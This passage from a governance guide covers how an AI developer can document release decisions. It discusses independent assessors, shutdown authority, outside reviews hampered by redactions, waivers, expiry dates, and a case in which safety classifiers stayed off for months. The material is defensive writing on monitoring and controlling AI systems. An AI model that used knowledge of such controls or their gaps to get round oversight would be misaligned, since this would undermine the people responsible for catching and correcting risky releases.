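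The company can separate the assessors' finding on whether a release meets the limits from the leadership's decision on whether to launch it. Nobody who wants to launch the release can edit the finding. The leadership may hold back a release that passed the assessment, but should need the board's approval to launch one that failed the assessment. If the company does launch a release that failed, the record should say so, give the reasons, and name those who agreed.

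The same question arises after release, when somebody may have to switch the system off. Barrett and colleagues consider a hypothetical case in which staff had ignored a shutdown procedure because decision-makers were under pressure to keep the system running. They suggest that an independent authority oversee shutdown decisions. In the invented release, the operators who can halt the agent should not need the sales team's permission.

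### Outside review

Outside reviewers can check whether a published verdict reflects the evidence behind it. For example, Anthropic's public risk report of August 2026 put the acceleration of its research below the safety threshold of 2. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a private version that was less certain. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, and the company said the acceleration might plausibly exceed 2 overall. It also thought the central estimate was more likely to be too high than too low.

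According to Brinsa, METR's November review suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public wording understated how close the company was to its threshold. METR still agreed with the main conclusion that the catastrophic risk was low, but readers of the public report could not have known that a small error would put the company over the threshold. When a result is this close, the company should publish the estimate and its range.

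In its review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. That concern is legitimate, but the redactions leave the public to trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. METR partly made up for this with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

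Outsiders who read only the redacted report can reach different conclusions. Cotra (2026) read the public assessment and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the project or see the unredacted report.

The terms of a review affect its value. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and called the review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. For the November assessment, METR also saw extensive other private data and had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact.

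A company that commissions a review should agree in advance what the reviewers can see and should give up any veto over their conclusions. Otherwise, the company could suppress an unfavourable review, and the published reviews would look better than the full set. Reviewers should also be able to state when a redaction hides something important.

### What the record must contain

A good record lets someone who took no part in the decision reconstruct it and tell when it no longer applies. The table shows a possible record for the invented release, with invented dates.

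| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version assessed | Agent 1.0, with its exact model, control settings, permissions and list of exempt accounts |
| Evidence dates | Tests from 2 to 20 November 2026 |
| Verdict | Not ready, because theft and misuse exceed their limits |
| Dissent | One assessor would pass the damaging-actions pathway at 0.4% and explains why |
| Waivers | None |
| Conditions for approval | Theft at or below 5%, misuse at or below 0.5%, and a wider margin for damaging actions |
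| Expiry | The test results lapse on 20 February 2027 |
| Triggers for reassessment | A new model, a change to a control or permission, a serious incident, or a successful new type of attack |
| Sign-off | Names of the assessors, the decision-maker and anyone who overruled them |

Recording the model version matters because people easily extend a verdict to a newer model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which concerns Anthropic's February risk report, explicitly covers only Claude Opus 4.6 and less capable models, not the later Claude Mythos Preview. Dates matter for the same reason. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of AI agents used inside four developers, gives its window as 16 February to 16 March.

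Assessors should write down any dissent before the final meeting, while it is still easy to disagree. If the record contains only the agreed verdict, a narrow majority will look like unanimity. Later reviewers may also use the dissent to decide where to look first if something goes wrong.

A waiver lets a release go ahead even though it doesn't meet a requirement. The record should include the requirement, the reason for the waiver, who approved it, any temporary protection and the waiver's end date. The assessors must then recalculate the whole pathway. If the company waived account monitoring for a month, attempts to misuse the invented release would succeed 5% of the time instead of 1%. Several small waivers can together remove most of a pathway's protection, so one person should keep a list of them all. Nobody should be able to waive a requirement if failing it alone would push a risk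 past its limit, because that would amount to changing the risk tolerance.

The expiry date means the company must reassess the system even if nobody notices a change. Three months is a reasonable starting point for a system whose model and attackers change quickly, and the company can extend it for controls that have proved stable. If the date passes without a new assessment, the approval should lapse automatically so that a busy team can't keep relying on an old one.

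Some changes can't wait for that date. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 11 months in its contractors' conversations with its models, a total of 133 million exchanges. In August, the company disclosed the gap and downgraded its February verdict, which it had published while the classifiers were off for those conversations. For every control that a verdict relies on, the company should therefore automatically check that the control is on for all the traffic it is supposed to cover. If the check fails, the company should suspend the approval until someone has recalculated the affected pathways.
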